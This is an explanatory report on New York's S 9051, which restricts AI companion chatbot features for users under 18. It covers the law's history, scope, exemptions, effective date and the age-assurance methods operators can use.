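# New York's ban on companion chatbot features for minors (S 9051)

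## What New York passed, and when it takes effect

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that behaves like a friend, partner or confidant. New York officials described these systems in a 2025 notice, reprinted by the local radio company Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. They said the systems may remember personal details, adapt their personality to the user's preferences and keep the user engaged. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reported a survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. General-purpose assistants can also fill this role. Yanes cited a June 2026 RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to chatbots such as ChatGPT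 or Gemini for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

That same month, the New York legislature passed S 9051 with no votes against it in either house. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The law adds a new Article 48 to the state's General Business Law and bans twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour, which it calls "unsafe AI companion features".

The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the banned features in items (a) to (l). Items (a) to (h) deal mostly with the chatbot presenting itself as a companion. It may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of feeling, or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user. It also may not offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It may not use health or other personal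 information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The chatbot may not mislead children about being a machine, and the attorney general can add more features by regulation. Items (i) to (l) cover outputs that promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, urge secrecy or isolation, put engagement ahead of safety guardrails, or are sexually explicit.

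The ban applies to operators, the people or businesses that provide chatbots. An operator may provide the twelve features to a user in New York State only if it has checked the user's age by a method the law accepts and does not know that the user is under 18. The attorney general enforces the ban and can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

The law restricts certain chatbot features for minors but lets them keep using chatbots. Much of the coverage, including the New York State Senate newsroom's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, has wrongly described it as a ban on chatbots for children, an error that matters to anyone who has to comply. After the law takes effect, a 15-year-old can still ask a chatbot about algebra or a bad week at school, but the operator may not give that teenager a chatbot that claims to have missed them. Operators must also give adults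 the restricted version until they pass an age check, so it is the default for everyone in the state.

### Article 47, the law already in force

New York had already regulated companion chatbots in Article 47 of the same General Business Law, which has applied since 5 November 2025. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez was its main author and later introduced S 9051. According to *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025), the provisions came from two of her earlier bills and passed as part of the 2025–26 state budget. Lawmakers approved them in May 2025 alongside a ban on AI deepfakes of minors, according to *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (WSKG, 2025).

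Article 47 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol that detects expressions of suicidal thinking or self-harm and directs the user to crisis services. The operator must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least once a day and again in conversations that run longer than three hours. The law largely leaves operators to decide how to detect a user in crisis and exactly what to do next, as shown by the list of decisions companies have to make in JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The attorney general enforces these duties, and any fines go to a suicide prevention fund within the state's Office of Mental Health. In November 2025, Hochul wrote an open letter reminding AI companies that the law had taken effect, as reported in WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

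These duties protect users of every age, but they put almost no limits on how a chatbot talks to them. Under Article 47 alone, a chatbot could play the girlfriend of a 14-year-old user all evening, as long as the reminder appeared on schedule and the crisis protocol worked. Article 48 restricts the role-play itself. It also covers many more products than Article 47 and expressly keeps the older law in force, so from January operators of companion products must comply with both.

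### From bill to law

Hochul proposed a version of the idea before Gonzalez introduced S 9051 on 27 January 2026. On 9 January, Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026) listed "disabling certain AI chatbot features for kids" among Hochul's proposals for the year, along with wider age verification on online platforms. Gonzalez developed the bill with the office of Attorney General Letitia James and with Common Sense Media, according to New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Assemblymember Alex Bores carried the matching Assembly bill, A 10379.

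Gonzalez chairs the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology, which approved the bill on 25 February and sent it to the Finance Committee. FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026) lists one committee vote of 7 to 0 and another with 20 members in favour. Senators then amended the bill twice while it was on the floor calendar. The second amendment, on 1 June, produced the final version, S 9051-B. Among other changes, the amendments removed a private right of action, which would have let injured people sue for themselves.

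Gonzalez was the only sponsor on the first printing of the Senate bill, and the final printing lists thirteen more senators. The New York State Assembly's *A10379 Summary* lists 36 co-sponsors besides Bores and identifies the last Assembly version, A 10379-C, as the same bill as S 9051-B.

Lawmakers adjourned in the first week of June, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026), and voted on S 9051 in the last days of the session. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on Thursday 4 June and the Assembly took it up the next day, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*. The Assembly vote was also unanimous, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group critical of the large technology companies.

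Nearly five months then went by. Supporters called on Hochul to sign, and her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that the governor would review the legislation, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. She signed it on Wednesday 28 October, together with a law on the security of internet-connected baby monitors. (The Fortune report, Gioino (2026), in *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*, puts the signing on Tuesday. The other reports agree on Wednesday, and so does the Senate's page for the bill, which lists the law as chapter 368, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).)

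Election Day was six days away, Hochul was on the ballot, and she had made restraining big technology companies a main issue of her campaign, as Gioino noted. The timing suited her, but it is hard to attribute the law itself to the election, because she had suggested the idea in January and no legislator voted against the bill.

### Supporters and opponents

Common Sense Media did most of the organised campaigning for the law. It says its campaign included near-daily contact with lawmakers and their staff, and two lobby days in Albany with dozens of parents and partner groups. It gave special thanks to Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The state teachers' union, New York State United Teachers, also welcomed the law, as did The Tech Oversight Project, which said the large technology companies had killed or gutted chatbot safety bills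 "in state after state" that year.

Attorney General James's office helped develop the bill, will enforce it, and can add to the list of banned features by regulation. Operators unsure how the state will interpret the vaguer items can look to what her office publishes for clues.

Business groups led the opposition. In a memo of 9 May, quoted by Bloomberg Government, the Business Council of New York State called the bill's definition of a chatbot overly broad and predicted that it "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which addressed an earlier draft, the council also argued that private lawsuits with punitive damages would create a litigation risk that nobody could quantify. It added that Article 47 had been in force for only about six months and that the state should let it work before adding another layer of regulation.

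The point about private lawsuits no longer applies, because the right to sue was removed from the bill. The argument for waiting is weaker than it looks, because Article 47 requires reminders and crisis referrals but doesn't stop a chatbot from posing as a friend. A few more months under Article 47 would have shown whether its measures help, but little about the effect of stopping that behavior.

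The law does not bar minors from chatbots, but it could lead to a ban in practice. An operator that cannot reliably switch off twelve loosely worded behaviours for some of its users could comply by turning away everyone who has not proved to be an adult. If enough companies do this, minors will in effect face the ban that headlines mistakenly reported. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the signing, a technology industry group warned more narrowly that teenagers could lose tutoring tools. The worry has some basis, because a tutor that praises a pupil's work or acts as a teacher comes close to breaking the bans on flattery and on claiming a professional relationship.

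Some of the criticism came from people who had not taken a side. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, told the Associated Press that several of the categories were broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

### The effective date

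Under Section 3, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Associated Press and Newsday reported that date in their coverage of the signing, as did Fingerlakes1.com's *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026). Operators had 65 days from signature to comply, which LaCasse (2026) called a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

Other dates have circulated, and some of the confusion is easy to explain. The first version of the bill printed by the New York State Senate would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, on 26 April 2027. The baby monitor law that Hochul signed the same day takes effect 90 days after signing, on 26 January. Her office announced both laws together and, as Stanciuc noted, promised the chatbot rules only "in the coming months". One news report gave 1 June 2027, which matches neither the first nor the last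 printed version of the bill.

A later date could still be right if the governor signed the bill after agreeing with legislative leaders on a chapter amendment, a change that the legislature passes afterwards. New York governors often make such deals and usually record them in an approval memo, and the Senate's page for S 9051 lists one of these memos. Press reports of the signing mention no agreed change, to the date or to anything else, so the June date may be a mistake or may reflect a deal that reporters left out.

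The uncertainty changes little for operators, because an agreement between the governor and legislative leaders does not change the law unless both houses pass an amendment. No such bill exists yet, and the next regular session opens in January, after the law has begun to apply. A company that plans for June is relying on an amendment that may not pass.

Operators also take a risk if they wait for the attorney general's regulations. The act let James start making rules as soon as Hochul signed it, but it takes effect whether or not those rules are ready. If no rules on age checks are in force on 1 January, operators must use a "reasonable age assurance method" that meets minimum standards in the act itself.

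## Deciding whether a chatbot is covered

A company can work out whether Article 48 applies to its product by answering five questions in order.

1. Is the product a generative AI system that people use through ordinary language, typed or spoken?
2. Does it give ongoing, adaptive responses?
3. Who provides it to the user?
4. Is the user physically in New York?
5. Does one of the three exemptions apply?

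Sections 1800, 1801 and 1805 of the final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), contain the definitions and exemptions behind these questions. A covered chatbot can still be lawful. As the ban is worded, an operator that offers none of the twelve unsafe features to anyone does not need to check ages.

### The definition

A covered AI companion is a generative AI system with a natural language interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Generative AI means models that produce synthetic text, images, audio or other content modelled on the data they were given. The definition therefore excludes telephone menus and help pages that select from prewritten replies.

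Article 48 does not define "ongoing" or "adaptive". On an ordinary reading, responses are ongoing if the conversation can continue past one answer, and adaptive if each answer depends on what the user has typed or said. A button that summarises a web page and takes no follow-up questions is probably not covered.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini meet every part of this definition. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that a product does not have to be designed or marketed as a friend to be covered. The statutory name and much of the news coverage are misleading on this point. The Associated Press, for instance, described the law as restricting "companion chatbot behavior", which the maker of a general assistant could easily take to mean other companies' products.

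No court or regulation has yet confirmed that the act covers general assistants. The act lists no products by name, and two days after the signing Bot Mutiny found no ruling or regulation applying it to a specific one. The best evidence of legislators' intent is the Assembly debate on 5 June, when members asked whether the bill would cover household devices and customer service bots. Bores, the Assembly sponsor, answered that products that add generative conversation could be covered because of what they do, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026). That account is an AI-written summary that misspells Bores's name and gets the effective date wrong, so it is weak evidence of his exact words, but the answer it reports fits the act's text.

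### How Article 47 defines an AI companion

The older law, Article 47, is much narrower. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. The system must do this in all three of the following ways: remembering earlier sessions and preferences to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that never asks unprompted how the user is feeling therefore arguably falls outside the law.

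Article 48 incorporates this definition but adds that covered AI companions are "not limited to" it. For most products, incorporating the definition makes no difference, because a generative chatbot that simulates a relationship already gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The definition could matter for a robot pet that reads a child's mood and plays recorded lines, since Article 47 also covers systems that use other kinds of AI.

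Article 48 borrows the older definition without paragraph (c), which contains all three of Article 47's exclusions: customer service systems, systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and internal business systems. The omission looks deliberate, because another part of the General Business Law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539*, adopts the whole Article 47 definition, including the exclusions, and adds another exclusion. Article 48 has its own exemptions for similar purposes, which are harder to meet on most points.

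### The operator and the user

The operator is any person, firm, association or other business entity that provides a covered AI companion to a user, including an affiliate, subsidiary or owner that does so. A company that builds its own model and runs its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is an operator. A business that rents a model and offers it through its own chat window is also an operator, and Brinsa warns such businesses not to treat compliance as their vendor's responsibility.

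A company that only supplies the model is less likely to be covered than it was under the earlier drafts. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the second printing of the bill, defined a "chatbot developer" as anyone who directly or indirectly creates a chatbot, and counted developers among the "responsible parties". It also defined an operator as anyone who provides a chatbot "directly or indirectly". The Business Council of New York State objected that model developers and cloud companies would be held responsible for products they did not control. The final amendment deleted the developer definition and the words "directly or indirectly", so it is hard to argue that a company becomes an operator just by selling access to a model.

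A covered user is anyone, including an adult, who uses the chatbot in New York State and is not acting for the operator. The definition is not limited to "personal use", as Article 47's is, so someone using an assistant for work counts unless the internal use exemption applies.

The law's geographic reach depends on where the user physically is. Section 1805 applies the law to conduct that occurs wholly or partly in New York, and treats conduct as wholly outside the state when the user is outside it. The law therefore covers a tourist from Ohio while in Manhattan, but not a teenager from Buffalo while on holiday in Florida. The operator's address makes no difference, so a company in California must comply for its users in New York, and a company in Brooklyn has no duty under Article 48 to a user in Texas.

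Operators therefore need to know where a user is at the time of the conversation, which a billing address does not reliably show. The act has no rule on how to determine location. It also does not expressly protect an operator that makes an honest mistake about location, whereas a user counts as a covered minor only if the operator actually knows that the user is under 18. A cautious operator could apply the New York restrictions everywhere, but this would also restrict users whom the law does not protect.

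### The exemptions

Article 48 exempts chatbots that an operator makes available solely for customer service, solely for efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance, or solely for a business's internal purposes. The table compares these exemptions with Article 47's exclusions and with the second draft of the bill.

| Purpose | Article 47 | Second draft of S 9051 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
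| Customer service | Excluded if a business uses the system only for this | Exempt if the chatbot only answers prompts directly and cannot discuss other topics | Exempt if the chatbot cannot discuss other topics |
| Efficiency, research or technical help | Excluded if this is the main purpose of the design and marketing | No exemption | Exempt if the chatbot cannot discuss other topics |
| Internal use | Excluded if a business uses the system only for this | Exempt for businesses and for state and local government agencies | Exempt for businesses |

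The customer service exemption covers help with orders and accounts, and information about what a business sells. Under the second draft, an exempt bot could only reply directly to prompts. The final text drops that restriction, so a shop's bot may tell a customer that a parcel is late without being prompted.

The final amendment added Article 48's exemption for efficiency, research and technical help. It is narrower than the similar exclusion in Article 47, under which a company can point to how it designed and marketed its product. Under Article 48, the chatbot must also be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A coding assistant that will also discuss the user's parents is not exempt, however it is advertised.

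That condition also applies to customer service bots. The law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the law lists the exceptions but omits the condition, so a company relying on the summary could wrongly conclude that its study aid was exempt.

The word "unable" also sets a strict standard. Companies usually narrow a chatbot by instructing the underlying model to decline other subjects, but users can sometimes get around those instructions. If a teenager gets a shoe shop's bot to discuss a break-up, the bot was literally able to respond. A court might accept a serious effort to block other topics, but the text makes no allowance for one. As worded, an operator whose bot fails the condition loses the exemption for the whole product, including conversations that were only about shoes.

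The word "research" can also be read broadly. The operator of a general question-answering service could argue that its specified purpose is research and that research can be about anything, so no topic is off-topic. That reading would exempt most general assistants. It would also give the off-topic condition no effect, which is a good reason to expect a court to reject it.

The exemption for internal use does not limit the topics a chatbot can discuss. A bank can give its staff, including a 17-year-old summer employee, an assistant that will discuss anything, as long as the bank makes it available solely for internal purposes or productivity.

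The January draft exempted only customer service and internal use, with no off-topic condition on either. Between January and June, the customer service exemption became stricter, research tools gained an exemption, and government agencies lost theirs. The main definition barely changed. The final amendment renamed the "advanced chatbot" a "covered AI companion", which sounds narrower but covers at least as much. It also added the reference to Article 47, but kept the second draft's wording for what such a system is.

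### Five cases

A general assistant on a consumer's phone is clearly covered. It generates language, holds a conversation and will discuss almost any topic, so no exemption applies and its operator must comply for users in New York. The same assistant is exempt when an employer provides it to staff solely for work.

A maths tutor that also chats is covered too. Article 48 has no exemption for education, so the company would have to argue that tutoring counts as "research or technical assistance", and the chatting would disqualify the tutor even if that argument succeeded. A tutor that can discuss only maths has a better claim to the exemption, but it is still uncertain because explaining fractions to a ten-year-old is not obviously research or technical help. For both versions, it is safer to assume the law applies and remove the banned features.

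Whether a video game character is covered depends on how the studio made it. A shopkeeper who recites scripted lines is outside the definition, but one whose replies to whatever the player types or says are written by a model meets it. S 9051 has no exemption for games or fiction. Its banned features include outputs suggesting that the system is a "fictional individual or character" that is human or alive, so a covered character's entire performance could be a banned feature. Article 47 would cover the same character only if the studio had designed it to simulate a lasting relationship in all three required ways.

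If a shop's help bot runs on another company's model, the shop is the operator because it provides the bot to customers. The bot is exempt if it can discuss only the shop's goods and services. If it will also write a poem or help with homework, the shop is operating a covered AI companion, probably without meaning to. The model's supplier is unlikely to be an operator. It is less clear whether a vendor that hosts the entire chat service under the shop's brand is an operator, since both companies could be said to provide the service.

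The school-provided assistant is the least certain of the five. A private school is a corporation or association and can be an operator. The definition of an operator does not mention public bodies, and the definition of a "person" ends with "any other form of business enterprise", which suggests that legislators had commercial bodies in mind. But New York law classes school districts as municipal corporations, and the definition of a "person" includes corporations, so a district might or might not be covered. The company that supplies the assistant is an operator if it provides the service to pupils itself, whatever the district's status. Pupils are not employees, so their use could not count as internal.

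The loss of the exemption for government agencies also affects adults. A vendor can provide an unrestricted assistant to a bank's employees without checking their ages. If it provides the same assistant to clerks in a state agency, the internal use exemption, as worded, does not apply, because the agency is not a business entity.

### The argument over breadth

Business groups argued that the definition covers far more than the products that prompted the law. The Business Council of New York State cited reading and language apps, accessibility tools, coding assistants, voice assistants and university research tools as examples, and said none of them posed the dangers of a companion chatbot. It wanted a definition matched to the risk, as in Article 47. It also warned that poorer pupils who use AI in place of a private tutor would be hurt most if companies withdrew these tools.

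The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made a similar case on the day of the Senate vote. CCIA (2026) added that restrictions could push minors towards foreign or underground companion services, and proposed protecting only children under 13. CCIA quoted the "advanced chatbot" definition that senators had renamed three days earlier, but the wording had hardly changed, so the objection still applies. After the signing, Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, said that companies might have to restrict homework help and coding tools, as Brinsa reported.

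Supporters replied that a narrow definition would miss the chatbots that most young people use. Common Sense Media said in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), updated on 19 May, that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than AI companions, and that general-purpose chatbots can cause the same types of harm. It argued that children who start with homework and move on to personal topics are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. The fact sheet gives no figure for how often this happens, but the death that supporters cited most, Adam Raine's, followed conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

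That is a strong reason to cover general assistants, whose makers could easily have avoided a definition based on marketing, but a much weaker reason to cover a reading app that can discuss only the page the child is reading. The off-topic condition separates these two kinds of product reasonably well, but the exemption that uses it is for efficiency, research and technical help, and a reading app may not serve any of these purposes. Legislators could have closed the gap by adding education to the exempt purposes and keeping the same condition. The Business Council had pointed out the missing education exemption in its objections to an earlier draft.

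## Finding out whether a user is under 18

Section 1801 of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) sets two conditions for turning on the banned features for a user. The user must not be a covered minor (someone the operator knows to be under 18), and the operator must have used a permitted method to determine that the user is not one.

### Four users

Suppose a companion app has four users in Brooklyn.

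If a 15-year-old gives her real birth date when she signs up, the operator knows she is a minor and must keep the features off. Article 48 has no exception for parental consent. By contrast, the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, allows a platform to give a minor a personalised feed with verifiable parental consent (New York State Senate, *Prohibition of addictive feeds*, 2024).

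An operator would break the law by giving the features to a 40-year-old who has never gone through an age check. It does not know him to be a minor, but it has not met the second condition. This is true even if he opened his account in 2023, because the act has no exemption for existing accounts.

Another 40-year-old has passed a permitted check. Both conditions hold, and the operator may give her the full version of the chatbot.

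If a 16-year-old who looks older than he is passes a face scan, the operator has used a permitted method to check his age. He is not a covered minor, because the operator does not know his age. As the act is worded, the operator may give him the companion features until it learns that he is 16.

If the operator had never checked that same 16-year-old's age, it would be breaking the law, even though it would know just as little about him. Fox Rothschild reads the act the same way, noting that most companion chatbot laws protect minors only where the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is under 18, while New York's shifts the burden of checking to the operator.

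An operator that honestly mistakes a minor for an adult after a proper check is probably not liable, though the act has no express protection for such errors. Under the SAFE for Kids Act, a platform that uses a compliant method and does not identify the user as a minor must presume that the user is an adult, unless it gains actual knowledge otherwise. But that presumption applies only "for the purposes of this article", meaning Article 45, and Article 48 has no equivalent. An operator that makes this mistake under Article 48 therefore has to rely on the definition of a covered minor.

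A court would probably reject a reply from the attorney general that a check that gave the wrong answer did not "determine" anything, because that reading would make every error a violation and leave the words "actual knowledge" with almost no effect. The check does have to be about age, as Section 1804 makes clear by referring to the user's "minor or adult status". Without that phrase, operators could argue, too literally, that they need only look through their own records and find no evidence of the user's age, because Section 1801 requires them to determine that a user is not a *covered* minor.

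Age checks are harder to apply to shared accounts. If a mother passes the check and her 13-year-old son then uses her account, the operator has not checked the son. A covered user is a person, not an account, and the act has no rule on how often to repeat a check or whether one check covers a household.

### Actual knowledge

Article 48 does not define "actual knowledge". The SAFE for Kids Act has the same test for a covered minor, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions*, and the attorney general's work on that act gives the best indication of how her office understands it. According to Kelley Drye's *AGs Fight To Keep Kids SAFE* (2025), the rules proposed in September 2025 listed four ways in which a platform could come to know that a user was a minor:

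- the minor stated their age, and the platform could reasonably connect the statement to the user
- an age check gave that result
- the platform held data for commercial purposes that would reveal the user's age status if it ran an age check on them
- the platform concluded in good faith from other reliable evidence that the user was a minor

The third item goes well beyond what most people would call knowledge. A company whose advertising records place a user in tenth grade would "know" her age even if no employee had ever looked at the records. The proposal also required platforms to investigate reports that a user was under age, and to reclassify the user within ten business days of gaining actual knowledge. These details come from the draft, so an operator should check them against the final rules. Even the final wording would not automatically apply to chatbots, because section 1801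 borrows Article 45's age-check methods but not its definitions. However, the same office enforces both laws and is unlikely to want the phrase to mean something different in each.

Chatbot operators receive far more evidence of this kind than most websites do, because teenagers mention their homeroom, learner's permit or fifteenth birthday in conversation. If a logged-in user types "I'm in ninth grade", that looks like a statement of age that the operator can connect to a user, whether or not an employee reads it. But the user could also be writing fiction, or be a teacher drafting a worksheet. An operator that sees such a message can lawfully turn the features off while it asks for a new age check, which costs much less than a later dispute over what the company knew.

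### The standard that applies on 1 January

Section 1801 points operators to the age-check methods permitted under the SAFE for Kids Act. Article 48 starts on 1 January 2027, but the SAFE for Kids rules don't start until 25 January. For the first 24 days, operators have to follow the fallback standard in section 1804, unless the attorney general has put separate chatbot rules into effect by then.

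An age assurance method is any way of establishing a user's age or age range. Under the fallback, the method must reasonably guard against circumvention and reasonably minimise how much of the collected information the operator keeps. The fallback has no accuracy target and does not require testing or certification.

An operator may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. Ticking a box marked "I am over 18" therefore doesn't establish that a user is an adult, but a sign-up form that asks for a birth date still identifies minors who answer truthfully. A user who told the operator she was 17 must pass an age check to get the full version when she turns 18, because the operator would otherwise be relying on her own statement to treat her as an adult.

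The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. An operator could meet this requirement with two checks that both rely on a driver's licence, as long as an outside company carries out one of them and tells the operator only that the user is an adult. A person with no licence or passport could then be limited to the restricted chatbot. LaCasse describes the rule as requiring one method that does not rely on government identification, which is stricter than what the bill requires.

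The duty to delete is in a separate subdivision and remains in force when the fallback lapses. An operator may use information collected for an age check only for that check, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless state or federal law requires the operator to keep it. On an ordinary reading, the deletion duty covers the selfie or the licence photo but not the result. If an operator had to delete the result too, it would have to check every user again at every visit.

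It is unclear whether the rest of the fallback ends on 25 January. Section 1804 applies "to the extent" that the attorney general's chatbot rules "or" the SAFE for Kids rules are not in effect. If James has issued no chatbot rules by then, an operator could argue that the SAFE for Kids rules have replaced the fallback, while the state could argue that the fallback continues alongside them. This matters because the SAFE for Kids rules generally do not require more than one method. An operator that offers two methods, one of which needs no government identification, meets the requirement under either reading. If a court blocked the SAFE for Kids rules, which face their own legal challenge, the fallback would apply again because of the words "to the extent".

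### The SAFE for Kids rules

James released the final rules on 28 July 2026. They appeared in the State Register the next day, according to the compliance company Captain Compliance, and the SAFE for Kids Act takes effect 180 days later. Legislators wrote that act for social media platforms, so a chatbot operator must work out which parts apply to it. The parts on whether a method is permissible clearly apply, because section 1801 refers to them.

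The rules allow three kinds of age assurance, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), and do not require a particular technology. Age verification confirms a user's age from identification or an official record. Age estimation analyses a physical or behavioural characteristic, such as a face in a selfie or a voice in a recording. Age inference uses other verified information, such as a validated email address or the user's activity on the platform.

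Whatever the technology, a method may wrongly pass only a limited share of minors. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the limits, which loosen as children approach 18:

| Age of the minor | Largest share a method may pass as adults |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

If a service had equal numbers of users aged 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, a method that only just met these limits would pass 5.6% of them, and more than half of those it passed would be 17. This spread of errors is sensible because a method strict enough to stop nearly every 17-year-old would also stop many 19-year-olds, and a companion chatbot is presumably less dangerous for someone a few months short of 18 than for a ten-year-old.

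A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it. But the researcher Amy Winecoff points out in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* (September 2026) that any such rate depends on which tricks the testers try and how often. For example, a system can catch 98% of printed photographs held up to a camera and still miss most faked video.

An accredited outside organisation must test and certify each method every year. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* lists what the tests cover: false positives and false negatives, inconclusive results, circumvention, encryption, and how the operator collects, separates and deletes data. Platforms must keep the test results and certificates for at least ten years. They must also keep a record of each attempted check for at least five years, including its date, the method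 that succeeded and the user's age status. These duties are compatible with the deletion rule only because it exempts records that the law requires. It is unclear whether the record-keeping duties bind chatbot operators, since keeping records is not a "method".

The certification requirement is harder for a chatbot operator to avoid, because an uncertified method is probably not permissible. An operator could lawfully start with an uncertified method on 1 January and need a certified one on 25 January. The act does not specify whether users who passed an age check between those dates would have to be checked again, so the safest course is to start with a method that meets the SAFE for Kids rules.

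The rules are more lenient about inconclusive results. If every method a platform offers gives an inconclusive result, and the platform doesn't otherwise know that the user is a minor, it may presume that the user is an adult. Inconclusive results also don't count towards the error limits, so a teenager who keeps sending blurred selfies might get an adult's feed without appearing in the platform's error rate. This presumption is a weak basis for turning on chatbot features, because section 1801 requires the operator to have determined that the user is not a covered minor. An inconclusive result doesn't establish that, so a cautious operator would leave the features off.

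### How the checks work, and how often they fail

A document check is the most direct method. The user photographs a driver's licence or passport, and software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. Many services also ask for a selfie to compare with the photo on the document. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, found that government ID checks give accurate information about legitimate users, but that many people have no such ID. Minors are especially likely to lack one. This matters less in New York, where only adults need to prove their age, than in places with an age limit of 16. The main weakness is that a willing adult, such as an older brother, can lend a minor his licence or sit in front of the camera himself.

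Face estimation needs only a camera. A model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the age of the person in a selfie without identifying them. It cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so operators usually set the pass mark well above the legal age. With a pass mark of 25, often called "Challenge 25", the system passes only people it estimates to be 25 or older and sends everyone else to another method. This stops most teenagers, but a 20-year-old will also fail, even if the software estimates their age perfectly.

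The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimation systems and publishes the results. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in the May 2026 update, the lowest rate of minors wrongly passing the Challenge 25 test was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, for an algorithm from the company Dermalog. An algorithm from Entrust wrongly rejected 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, the lowest and second-lowest rates in the programme so far. These results are not evidence that a single system can make both errors rarely, because they come from different algorithms, and lowering one kind of error usually raises the other.

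The results may also overstate how well the technology works in practice. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a report on one vendor's algorithm, describes the test photographs as visa pictures, police mugshots, and images taken at immigration offices and border crossings. Some of these are poorly lit or taken at an angle, but hardly any of the people in them were trying to look older. A 15-year-old at home can use make-up, a friend's face or a faked video to pass as an adult. Rescorla and colleagues note that faked video is a bigger problem on desktop computers than on phones, because users can more easily install software that bypasses the camera.

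Email-based checks estimate a user's minimum likely age from where their email address has been used before, such as with a mortgage provider, credit card company or utility. Andy Lulham, the chief operating officer of the age-check company Verifymy, explains the method in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026). The company does not read the user's messages. An address used to pay an electricity bill for ten years almost certainly belongs to an adult. But an adult who created a new address to protect their privacy looks much like a teenager, and a teenager can type in a parent's address unless the operator makes them open a message sent to it. *New NYS law aims to block kids from personalized social media feeds* (Hughes, 2026) reports that platforms may check phone numbers in the same way.

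In behaviour-based prediction, a model estimates whether someone is a minor from how they use a service, without requiring anything extra from them. Rescorla and colleagues consider this better as a backup than as the main check, because it cannot assess new users. This limitation matters less for a chatbot in New York, because new users can start with the restricted version, which is always lawful, and move to the full version once the model has enough data to judge that they are an adult.

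Predicting a user's age may conflict with the ban. If a model searches last month's conversations for references to school before the user has passed an age check, it is using the kind of old personal information that item (f) prohibits. Article 48 has no exception for age checks, although the operator could argue that the age model is separate from the chatbot and never affects what it says. It would be safer to use signals that are not personal confidences, such as the hours when an account is active.

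Little data exists for comparing these methods. NIST's tests cover methods that analyse faces, not those that use email histories or chat behaviour. Certification under the SAFE for Kids rules will produce error rates for every certified method, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that nobody has to publish them.

### What AI companies use

The large AI companies had begun checking users' ages before Hochul signed the law, mostly by predicting them. OpenAI started rolling out an age prediction model for ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The company said the model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. Adults wrongly placed in the under-18 version can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. Character.AI, which runs one of the best-known companion apps,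 barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025 and combined its own age model with outside tools. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18 and looks for signs in conversations that a user is younger.

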